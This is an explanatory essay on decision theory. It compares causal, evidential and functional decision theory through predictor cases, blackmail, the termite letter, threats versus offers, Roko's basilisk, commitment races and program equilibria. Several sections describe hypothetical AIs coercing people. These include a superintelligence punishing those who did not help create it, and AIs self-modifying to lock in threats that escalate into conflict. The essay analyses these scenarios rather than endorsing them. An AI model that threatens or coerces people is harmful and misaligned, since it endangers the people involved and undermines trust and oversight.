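| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two cases, but Ahmed's challenge concerns the third, so her success doesn't answer it. Schwarz therefore looks more closely at what CDT recommends in the third case, and finds that no act or state of indecision is stable. If the agent is undecided, she can be sure that Death has foreseen how the tie will break, so indecision looks worse than going straight to either city. If she becomes sure that she will buy the coin, going straight to a city again looks better, because it offers the same 50% chance without the fee.

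Schwarz admits that this is awkward but finds it intuitive. He imagines that the fee is the loss of both arms, so an agent who is sure she will buy the coin thinks she could have gone to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and kept her arms. He suggests that decision theory might give no guidance here, or that it might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. One such rule would rank each option by how good it looks when the agent is sure of taking it, and buying the coin would rank highest.

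This rule gives a sensible answer, but it borrows from EDT to do so. As Skyrms had noted, the value of an act to someone already sure of performing it is Jeffrey's evidential value. The agent would therefore use CDT when its advice was stable and switch to evidential values when it wasn't.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu (2018) also defends CDT and observes that Ahmed's story, like many alleged counterexamples, relies on an adversary with fantastic predictive power. The next case does not rely on such an adversary.

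### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may purchase one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

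Whichever box he buys, it contains $3 only if the prediction was wrong, which has a probability of 0.25. Each box costs $1, so his average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, whereas he would lose nothing by buying neither.

A causal buyer reasons differently. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box, respectively.

1. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁.
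2. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
3. At least one box therefore has a probability of 50% or more of being full.
4. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

So he buys. Both calculations are correct, but in his, the causal buyer leaves out the evidence that his choice gives him about the prediction. Once he has paid, he takes that evidence into account and thinks his box is worth only $0.75. He can foresee this, although Arntzenius credited standard CDT with avoiding foreseeable regret.

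The seller only needs to predict better than chance, not with 75% accuracy. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. A causal buyer then expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but on average he loses $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055.

EDT recommends buying nothing, because someone who buys either box loses $0.25 on average. FDT recommends the same if the seller's forecast depends on the buyer's decision function.

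Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She has not predicted whether the buyer will accept. The buyer knows that if the sale goes ahead he will buy a box, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event, so he expects to lose $0.25. He pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. This is a Dutch book, a series of deals that guarantees a loss. Demski had sketched a related argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which he later replaced with a better version.

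### How causal theorists can reply

A causal theorist could say that every theory loses to some opponent. Weatherson (2024) argues similarly in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that someone could reward agents for using a particular theory. But their buyer gives up money to the seller when he could have walked away with no loss. So anyone who could predict causal agents would have a reason to offer them these boxes, whereas few people have any reason to stage Newcomb's problem.

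Another reply is that a rational agent can avoid being predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that most people can do this. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. An agent that is itself a deterministic program has even less chance of hiding its choice from a seller who knows its code.

A buyer with an unpredictable coin could choose a box at random and gain $0.50 on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin, since the toss can't have a higher expected value than the better box. The seller can also discourage randomising by emptying both boxes if she sees the buyer do it. Randomising would then lose money, so a causal buyer would choose a box without tossing the coin.

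Causal theorists might defend the buyer's response to the Monday offer by comparing it with Newcomb's problem. They already give different advice before and after the prediction there, because the agent loses her influence over it in between. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's view changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one. This seems right, and even a theorist who rejects arguments from sequences of choices still has to explain the original sale, which involves only one choice.

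Requiring ratifiability doesn't repair CDT, because no option is ratifiable. If the buyer is sure that he will buy one box, the other looks better. If he is sure that he will buy neither, both are probably full, so he should buy one.

The buyer could instead follow whatever plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse the Monday offer, because buying nothing is better than paying $0.20, and so avoid the certain loss. But this rule doesn't stop him from buying a box when the sale is the only decision. It also makes his choices depend on irrelevant history. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. He would take one box, because he would have committed to that on Thursday. Without the peppermint decision, he might have had no earlier decision to make, and would then take both boxes.

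A more promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has one exact probability for each forecast. He could instead use a range of probabilities, including some on which the first box is probably empty and some on which the second is, and judge each option by its worst case. He then buys neither box, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates. An agent following the same rule would also buy Ahmed's coin, if he takes seriously both the possibility that Death is in Damascus and the possibility that Death is in Aleppo. Going to either city then has a worst case of $0, while the coin is worth $499 wherever Death is.

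The drawback is that a pessimistic agent may refuse both of two complementary bets, such as a fair-priced bet on rain and another against it, whereas an agent with exact probabilities who maximises expected utility will always accept at least one. The pessimistic agent also has to decide how wide his range of probabilities should be. If it is too wide, he will turn down many ordinary opportunities.

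Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that their case is devastating for orthodox CDT, but accept that a substantially modified version might survive. Their argument doesn't by itself show that one-boxing is rational, since the pessimistic buyer avoids the loss and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### When the best act is dominated

Levinstein and Soares try to rule out any repair that keeps the dominance principle. In their case "Death on Olympus", the agent may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she escapes Death, she lives forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501. Her net payoffs are:

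| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities pay more than Olympus in every column, so any theory that forbids causally dominated acts, including the pessimistic repair, must reject the climb. But Death is a perfect predictor, so an agent who goes to either city gets $0, while one who climbs gets $500. EDT and FDT recommend climbing. Levinstein and Soares say that Wolfgang Spohn's unusual version of CDT, which also takes one box in Newcomb's problem, may be the only causal theory that doesn't reject the climb.

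They think the correct answer here is much less controversial than in Newcomb's problem. A committed causal theorist may disagree, because the case again sets dominance against the evidence from the agent's choice. If she climbs and meets Death there, she would have lived forever had she stayed in Damascus. But the causal position is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem, because an agent who has settled on either city will wish she had chosen the other, while a two-boxer can be sure of her choice and still think it best.

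### Where evidential and functional decision theory part

EDT and FDT agree in all these cases when the forecast depends on the agent's decision function. They can disagree when a hidden trait influences her act, as in Joyce's "Murder Lesion", where an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A fifth of the population have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake, so they always miss and make the despot worse. People without it always hit. Four fifths of people with the lesion shoot, compared with a tenth of those without it. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

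Before considering what her choice might reveal, the agent expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 from shooting. But two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, and the average result for those who shoot is about −16.7. An evidential agent with no other evidence about whether she has the lesion therefore refrains. A causal agent at first favours shooting, becomes less sure as she leans towards it, and reaches equilibrium when she puts her chance of having the lesion at 25%.

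FDT's answer depends on how the lesion works. Levinstein and Soares describe one version in which some people shoot or refrain automatically, regardless of what FDT recommends, while the rest follow it. The lesion affects which automatic response a person is likely to have, but not whether she follows FDT. Of those who follow FDT, 20% have the lesion, so FDT recommends shooting. Levinstein and Soares admit that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors that no decision theory can control. Causal theorists give a similar explanation for why two-boxers tend to find the opaque box empty.

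The Psychopath Button raises the same difficulty for FDT. Levinstein and Soares prefer to think of a psychopath as someone disposed to make certain choices. On this view, the agent would be a psychopath if her decision function returned "press", so she refrains. But they also allow that psychopathy could affect her actions directly, bypassing her reasoning as the lesion does. In that case, she would press the button under FDT if her initial chance of being a psychopath was low enough.

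## Threats from a predictor: when to refuse

Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller makes money from agents who follow causal decision theory by predicting which box they will buy. A blackmailer who can predict people can profit more simply, by threatening only those who will pay. People therefore have a reason to be the sort of person who refuses. But once a threat has arrived, refusing can mean accepting a disaster to avoid a small payment.

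### Blackmail by a predictor

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher has its source code and can predict it perfectly. The researcher has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a $100 million payment from the AI will stop it. The cautious researcher will release the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay.

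Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with smaller sums. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions about the agent are never wrong. The agent learns by letter that the program is running.

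Under CDT, she should pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. She should also pay under EDT, because an agent who already has the letter can expect to lose far less if she pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so causal and evidential agents both get the letter. An agent who was certain to refuse would never have received it. Causal and evidential agents can work this out too, so before the blackmailer made her prediction, either would pay for a way to bind herself to refuse.

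An FDT agent refuses to pay, and she doesn't need to bind herself to do so. She compares the two outputs her decision function could have on seeing the letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees it and runs the program, which costs her $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and leaves her alone. She leaves the $1,000 beside a full transparent box for the same reason.

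### "Not on the table"

Schwarz finds this advice as insane as FDT's advice about transparent boxes. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz says of course you should pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are unlikely to receive threats, but he can't see how that matters to someone who has already received one, since avoiding the blackmail "isn't on the table".

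He adds two conditions to rule out easy replies. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so a person who refuses could end up in this position. You are also certain that you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage future blackmailers.

One of FDT's defenders replied that the person facing the choice may be only a hypothetical figure in the predictor's reasoning, as some also say about the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

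Schwarz's remedy, as with the twins, is to change what people want. Someone with enough pride would rather see both herself and the blackmailer ruined than give in. CDT then recommends refusing, and a blackmailer who knows about her pride will leave her alone. To refuse a demand for $1,000 when the harm is $1,000,000, she must value defying the blackmailer at more than $999,000.

A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that this abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, because a decision theory should help an agent get what she already wants. Pride can also leave an agent worse off, because she refuses everyone who threatens her, including people who send the same threat to everybody, proud or not.

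### How accurate the blackmailer must be

FDT doesn't recommend refusing every threat. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always recognises payers but has a 0.09% chance of mistaking a refuser for a payer. A policy of paying then costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. An FDT agent refuses even with the letter in her hand, although she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. If the chance of a mistake were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (They print this second figure as 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

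Simple arithmetic gives a more general rule, though neither they nor Schwarz state it. Let D be the demand, H the harm, and q the probability that the blackmailer predicts correctly, which is the same for payers and refusers. Assume she threatens everyone she expects to pay and nobody else, and always carries out the threat if the victim refuses.

- A payer receives a threat with probability q, so she loses qD on average.
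- A refuser receives a threat with probability 1 − q, so she loses (1 − q)H on average.

Refusing is the better policy if (1 − q)H is less than qD, which means that

q > H / (H + D).

Suppose the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $100,000. Refusing is then better only if the predictor's accuracy is above a threshold of about 99.01%. At 99% accuracy, refusing is slightly worse, because refusers lose $1,000 on average and payers lose $990. At 99.9%, refusers lose $100 and payers lose $999, so refusing is much better.

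| Demand | Harm | Refusing is better if accuracy exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 50.3% |
| $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 99.01% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.90% |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

The bottom row is Schwarz's case, if we value ruin at $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million predictions. In October 2022, a reader made a similar point, that if there is some chance the blackmailer threatens people without considering how they will respond, FDT recommends paying a small enough demand, and that chance determines how small it must be. Schwarz agreed but replied that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend losing everything to save $1.

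His objection therefore holds, but only for blackmailers who predict far better than any human. When a human blackmailer makes a tiny demand, FDT gives the same advice as common sense. The theories disagree much more often about large demands. If someone demands $99,000 to prevent a loss of $100,000, refusing is the better policy even when the blackmailer predicts only slightly better than chance. But a causal agent who has received the threat will pay, because paying saves $1,000.

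The threshold for refusing depends on how the blackmailer behaves. If she is better at recognising one group than the other, refusing is better only when the refusers' chance of being threatened, divided by the payers' chance, is less than D/H, the demand divided by the harm. If she threatens everybody, the two chances are equal, so paying is better whenever the demand is smaller than the harm. If she carries out only half of her threats, the expected harm halves, and in the $1,000 and $100,000 case the threshold falls from 99.01% to about 98.04%. If she bluffs so often that the expected harm is less than the demand, causal and evidential agents will also refuse.

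A prompt in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives a language model examples of threats to ignore. A delusional person threatens an immortal being with death, a stranger demands $10 billion from someone with an average income, and a protester tells a manufacturer he will stop watering his own houseplants. No decision theory would recommend giving in to these. But the prompt also tells the model to always give in to highly effective threats, such as a hacker's demand for $10,000 to keep a company's customer data private. Causal and evidential agents would pay the hacker too. An FDT agent would also need to know how the hacker chose the company. Refusing may be the better policy if he looks for companies that pay ransoms, but it won't make an attack less likely if he attacks any company with weak security.

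### The termite letter

A predictor can also get money from evidential agents without threatening them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts, without error, how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

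- She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
- She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. The problem is known as XOR blackmail, after the logician's "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. There are four possible outcomes:

| | She has termites | She has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, and she loses $1,000,000 | She gets the letter and loses $1,000 |
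| She would refuse | She gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 | No letter, and she loses nothing |

Her policy affects the circumstances in which she gets the letter, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, payers lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while refusers lose an average of $10,000.

An evidential agent nevertheless pays once she has the letter. If she pays, she can be sure she has no termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, she can be sure she has them, so she loses $1,000,000.

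Causal and FDT agents both refuse, but for different reasons. A causal agent treats the state of the house as fixed, so paying costs her $1,000 whether or not there are termites. An FDT agent reasons that her decision affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites. The two theories also disagree about what would have happened if a refuser with termites had paid. FDT implies that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, whereas causal decision theory implies that the letter would still have come, so an infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

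In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, an AI investor thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal uses the same method to ask for $100 million. A policy of paying loses an average of $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for a policy of refusing, because an investor that would pay receives the request in the 99.6% of cases where there is no scandal.

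An evidential agent may pay even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose he is 99% accurate about her and the prior chance of termites is 1%. Once she has the letter, the chance of termites is about 0.01% if she pays and 50% if she refuses, so she expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing. FDT recommends refusing at any level of accuracy, because the predictor's mistakes affect only who gets a letter. In ordinary blackmail, FDT's advice depends on accuracy, because a mistaken prediction exposes a refuser to harm she would otherwise have avoided.

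An evidentialist could point out that letter recipients who pay lose far less than those who refuse. The same kind of comparison supports one-boxing. But the predictor sends the letter to payers without termites and refusers with them, so the two groups differed before anyone decided whether to pay. Causal theorists raise the same objection to comparing one-boxers with two-boxers. A supporter of FDT can accept the objection for termites but not for the boxes, because the boxes' contents depend on the agent's decision function, while termites, like the smoker's lesion, don't.

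Yudkowsky and Soares say that the tickle defence can't help the evidential agent, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. This makes the termite letter a better test of EDT than the smoking lesion. They also say that requiring ratifiability doesn't help, since she pays even if she knows she will pay. But whether it helps depends on which version of the ratifiability test she uses. In Skyrms's version, an agent who is sure she will pay concludes that her house is free of termites, and would then do better to keep her $1,000. Only refusing passes this test, though here too the test relies on a causal judgement.

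Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend taking one box. The termite letter supports the charge better, since neither CDT nor FDT recommends paying. Before any letter arrives, an agent who follows EDT and puts the chance of termites at 1% would pay up to $990 to have her post burned unread. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presents the termite problem as one where EDT fails, though it succeeds in cases such as Death in Damascus.

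### Telling a threat from an offer

The termite predictor doesn't threaten to do anything, and the letter in LessWrong's *Termite dilemma* makes clear that the sender didn't cause the infestation. Yudkowsky objects there to the name "XOR blackmail" because people don't normally use "blackmail" this way. He has a point, but threats are hard to define precisely, and anyone who follows a rule such as "never give in to threats" needs a definition.

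The blackmailer and the driver who finds Parfit's hitchhiker in the desert both want $1,000, and both act on a prediction of whether the agent will pay, but FDT recommends paying only the driver.

| | If the forecast is that she will pay | If the forecast is that she won't |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | Rescues her, which costs her $1,000 | Leaves her to die |
| The blackmailer | Threatens her, which costs her $1,000 | Leaves her alone |

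The agent wants drivers to choose her and blackmailers to choose someone else. If she knows how the other party responds to each forecast of her behavior, she can compare the policies without deciding what counts as a threat. But in most real disputes she doesn't know this and has to judge from what the other side says and does.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) classifies a message between negotiating agents as a threat if the sender conveys that it will make the other side's position worse unless the other side changes. For example, "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" is a threat. Saying that the negotiation may fail, or that the sender is prepared for this, is a threat only if the sender uses that possibility to pressure the other side.

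This rule still needs a baseline for judging what counts as "worse". The obvious choice is what would have happened if the other party had done nothing. A blackmailer leaves the victim worse off than that whether she pays or refuses, while a trader gives her a chance to do better. But suppose a bystander will save a drowning child only if the parents pay $1,000. This baseline makes the bystander's proposal an offer, yet most people would call it extortion because they think the bystander ought to save the child anyway. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public because they disagree about what should normally happen.

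Another suggested way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask what the other party would do if she thought you didn't respond to incentives. A kind bystander's demand for money to save the child is a threat, because she would then save the child for nothing, while the same demand from an indifferent bystander is an offer, because she would walk past. This test captures an important feature of blackmail, that the blackmailer creates the danger only because she hopes you will pay to avoid it. But it also gives people a reason to become cruel, since someone who would do harm for its own sake could present her threats as offers to refrain.

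Readers' comments on Schwarz's post led to a case in which the baseline is especially hard to choose. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20, and on Friday she asks him to give back $9. She can't make him do it, but she convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend, and that she would have paid him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because $11 is better than $10. If Alice would otherwise have paid him $10, he is a dollar better off. But if he had already earned the $20, as in the reader's original story about a dog walker, then Alice got $9 from him because she was prepared to cheat him.

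The same difficulty arises in bargaining theory, which needs a "disagreement point", the result each side gets if they fail to agree. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers what this point should be for agents who cooperate because their choices are correlated, without communicating. One candidate is the equilibrium they would reach if each pursued its own interests. Another is John Nash's "threat point" of 1953, for which each side chooses its fallback action to strengthen its bargaining position. Bargaining from the threat point can produce a result worse than an ordinary equilibrium. Agents who never communicate can't make explicit threats, but the paper argues that threats may still matter to them. It leaves the choice of disagreement point to future work.

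### Giving in some of the time

An agent who always refuses will suffer badly if someone threatens her by mistake. One proposal is to give in at random, just rarely enough that no one can expect to gain by threatening her. This proposal builds on a method that Yudkowsky described for dividing money. Suppose two people can share $10 only if the second accepts the split the first proposes, and the second thinks $5 each is fair. If the first offers $4 and keeps $6, the second accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The first then expects slightly less than $5, so an unfair offer earns less than a fair one. The second still gets $4 most of the time.

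The proposal applies the same method to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. If both drive straight, each loses 100. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains nor loses. They could fairly decide who swerves by tossing a coin, which would give each an average of 2.

Suppose that one driver instead commits herself to driving straight. If the other swerves with probability s, the committed driver expects

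5s − 100(1 − s) = 105s − 100.

The committed driver averages less than 2, the average from tossing the coin, if the probability s that the other driver swerves is below about 97.1%. The proposal is therefore to swerve 97% of the time, which gives the committed driver an average of 1.85. The driver who follows this policy loses an average of 3.97, compared with 100 if she never swerves.

Blackmail works similarly if carrying out the threat hurts the blackmailer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if the agent refuses. If the agent pays 99.8% of the time, the blackmailer loses about $1,000 per threat on average. If the blackmailer threatens anyway, the agent loses about $3,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 lost by always refusing. But if the blackmailer loses nothing by publishing the information, even a small chance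 of payment can make the threat profitable. The agent must then refuse every time, or pay so rarely that the blackmailer can't cover the cost of making threats.

This is more attractive than always refusing, but it requires a lot of knowledge. The agent has to know roughly what the other party stands to gain and lose. If she has no idea, the proposal is to refuse. The other party has to know her policy, or it won't deter them. They must also be unable to predict her random choice, because a blackmailer who could predict it would threaten her only when she was going to pay.

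Under the proposal, a driver should also treat an opponent that can't respond to incentives, such as a stone on the road, like any other opponent. Its supporters argue that people would otherwise find ways to put stones in her path. But if a stone got there by chance, crashing into it 3% of the time achieves nothing. Under FDT, she should swerve every time, because the stone's position doesn't depend on her decision function.

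### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about the risks to humanity's survival but had not given everything they could spare to reduce them. The expectation of punishment would push people to contribute, which would make the AI more likely to exist. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* sets out his argument, which relied on logical decision theories such as timeless decision theory. The threat is called a basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because it would supposedly apply only to people who had heard of it.

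Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should pursue human goals in a way that allowed for moral progress. Roko thought that such an AI might resort to blackmail to exist sooner, and concluded that nobody should build it.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. The ban attracted attention, and many outsiders assumed that LessWrong's users believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* says that they generally didn't. Yudkowsky later explained that he hadn't thought Roko was right, but had worried that some other version of the idea might work and saw no benefit in spreading it. Roko had reported that the idea gave one person terrible nightmares.

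The argument has five main premises:

1. A superintelligent AI will exist, and its goals would have been better served if people had helped to create it sooner.
2. It will be able to find out who knew about it and didn't help.
3. People today can predict accurately what it will do.
4. It will carry out the punishment, although by then people have already made their choices.
5. People who understand this will do what it wants.

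LessWrong illustrates the reasoning with Bob, a program that will run in the future, and Alice, who lives earlier and knows his source code. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Alice is certain that Bob will exist, reading the code seems to be enough to make her pay, even though he has never communicated with her. This reverses the usual arrangement, because the victim has to predict the blackmailer.

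If the AI follows CDT, the fourth premise fails. Punishing people for what they did can't cause them to have acted differently, so it would only waste resources. An AI that follows evidential decision theory has no reason to punish anyone either. It already knows when people built it and who helped, so punishing them would not be evidence of a better past.

If the AI follows FDT or updateless decision theory, the argument is harder to dismiss, because these theories can recommend carrying out a policy after the occasion for it has passed. But a policy of punishing people helps the AI only if a different policy would have changed their behavior. For that, they would have to have predicted the AI accurately, as Alice predicts Bob by reading his code. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to put themselves in this position even if they tried. People who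 have only a vague idea of a possible AI will believe the same things about it whether or not it would punish them. The AI would therefore do best if people believed its threat but it never carried the threat out.

The fifth premise also depends on the decision theory. Someone who firmly believed that the AI would punish her could have a causal reason to help, because her choice now would affect what happened to her later. Under EDT she should help too, just as she should give in to ordinary blackmail. Causal and evidential agents are safe only because they have no good reason to believe in the punishment. An FDT agent has a further reason to refuse, since an AI that predicts her accurately gains nothing by threatening someone who won't give in. In 2010, Yudkowsky held that agents should accept mutually beneficial deals of this kind and ignore the blackmail, though he acknowledged that he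 couldn't yet prove this formally. LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* notes that nobody has formally shown that any logical decision theory gives in to blackmail. If one did, that would suggest it wasn't the best theory.

We can imagine an AI that would punish people for refusing to help build it, but we can just as easily imagine another that would punish people for helping to build the first. With no evidence about which is more likely to exist, a person trying to avoid punishment would have no more reason to help than to refuse. The argument that even a tiny chance of an enormous punishment outweighs the burden of helping therefore faces the same familiar difficulty as Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God to avoid the risk of an infinite loss.

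## Agents that predict each other

A blackmailer who threatens only people she expects to pay follows a fixed rule, so her victim can look for the best policy against it. In many conflicts, neither side follows a fixed rule. Each acts on what it expects the other to do, and both know this. Being predictable can then be as useful as predicting well, but two agents who both try to benefit from being predictable can ruin each other.

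### Winning at Chicken

Suppose one of the two drivers in Chicken throws her steering wheel out of the window while the other watches. With the same payoffs as before, he can swerve and lose 1 or drive straight and lose 100, so he swerves and she gains 5.

The economist Thomas Schelling made such moves central to the study of bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls his early idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". According to *Strategic moves and commitment*, a commitment has to be observable and irreversible to work. If the other driver doesn't see the wheel go, or thinks she has a spare, he has no new reason to swerve.

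In a game of chicken, a driver facing a good predictor may not need to throw away her steering wheel to show that she won't swerve. If she is certain to drive straight, the predictor foresees it, and his best reply is to swerve. His skill at prediction works against him, because she could not rely on a poor predictor to swerve.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers what happens when both sides understand this and choose only by expected consequences, without caring how their options arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to credible threats unless its reputation matters enough. Each side therefore gains by committing first, which gives it a reason to commit as early as possible.

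"Before" refers here to how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time, because an agent can't give way to a commitment it hasn't yet considered. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking very hard about the other, even though that is a bad time to make an irrevocable decision.

Two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment will crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs, gives a similar example in its research agenda of April 2026. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before discovering that together they have claimed 120%.

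Updateless decision theory doesn't obviously help. Kokotajlo argues that an agent that becomes updateless is in effect making many commitments at once, so it also has to decide how long to think first. He once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad he had no way to bind himself to it.

### Why "never give in" is not enough

Refusing every threat works well against a blackmailer who avoids people who refuse. But in the game of Chicken, each driver can see the other as the one making the threat, and they crash if both have committed to never giving in to threats.

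A better rule would define bullying, but two sensible agents may define it differently. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs separately bind themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

These two standards can lead to very different divisions. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two AIs can divide $100, the second has no use for more than $50, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, so the first gets $66.67 and the second $33.33. If each AI has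 committed itself to insisting on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $116.67, even though each demand is fair by the standard behind it.

One objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo answers that the agents would collectively do better to wait and learn more, but each has an incentive to commit sooner, when it may not yet be wise enough to see the danger. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, just by altering its code, and could prove to others that it had done so. He adds that some AIs might be hard to retaliate against. He doesn't claim to be certain that the problem is serious.

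Letting agents revoke their commitments may not solve this problem. Each AI could demand 60% unless it found that the other had made an incompatible demand. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI known to back down in this case invites others to demand more, so it may prefer an unconditional commitment. Another proposal makes every commitment provisional for a fixed period, after which each side confirms or withdraws it based on what the others have done, but the decision to confirm can start a new race to commit.

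*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent agent could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had committed itself. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal would stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. Not simulating the other side protects an agent from being bullied, but the agent then commits without knowing what the other side will do, which is how incompatible commitments arise. An agent can avoid guaranteed disaster by giving in at random, just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable, but only if it adopts that policy before binding itself to something worse.

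### Programs that read each other's code

Mutual prediction can also help agents cooperate. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program to play for her. Each program can read the other's code before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

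Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1. Both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise defect." The programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect and the player who changed would get at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch.

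This kind of cooperation breaks down easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program, without changing what it does, is enough to make the other defect. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle, and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing code.

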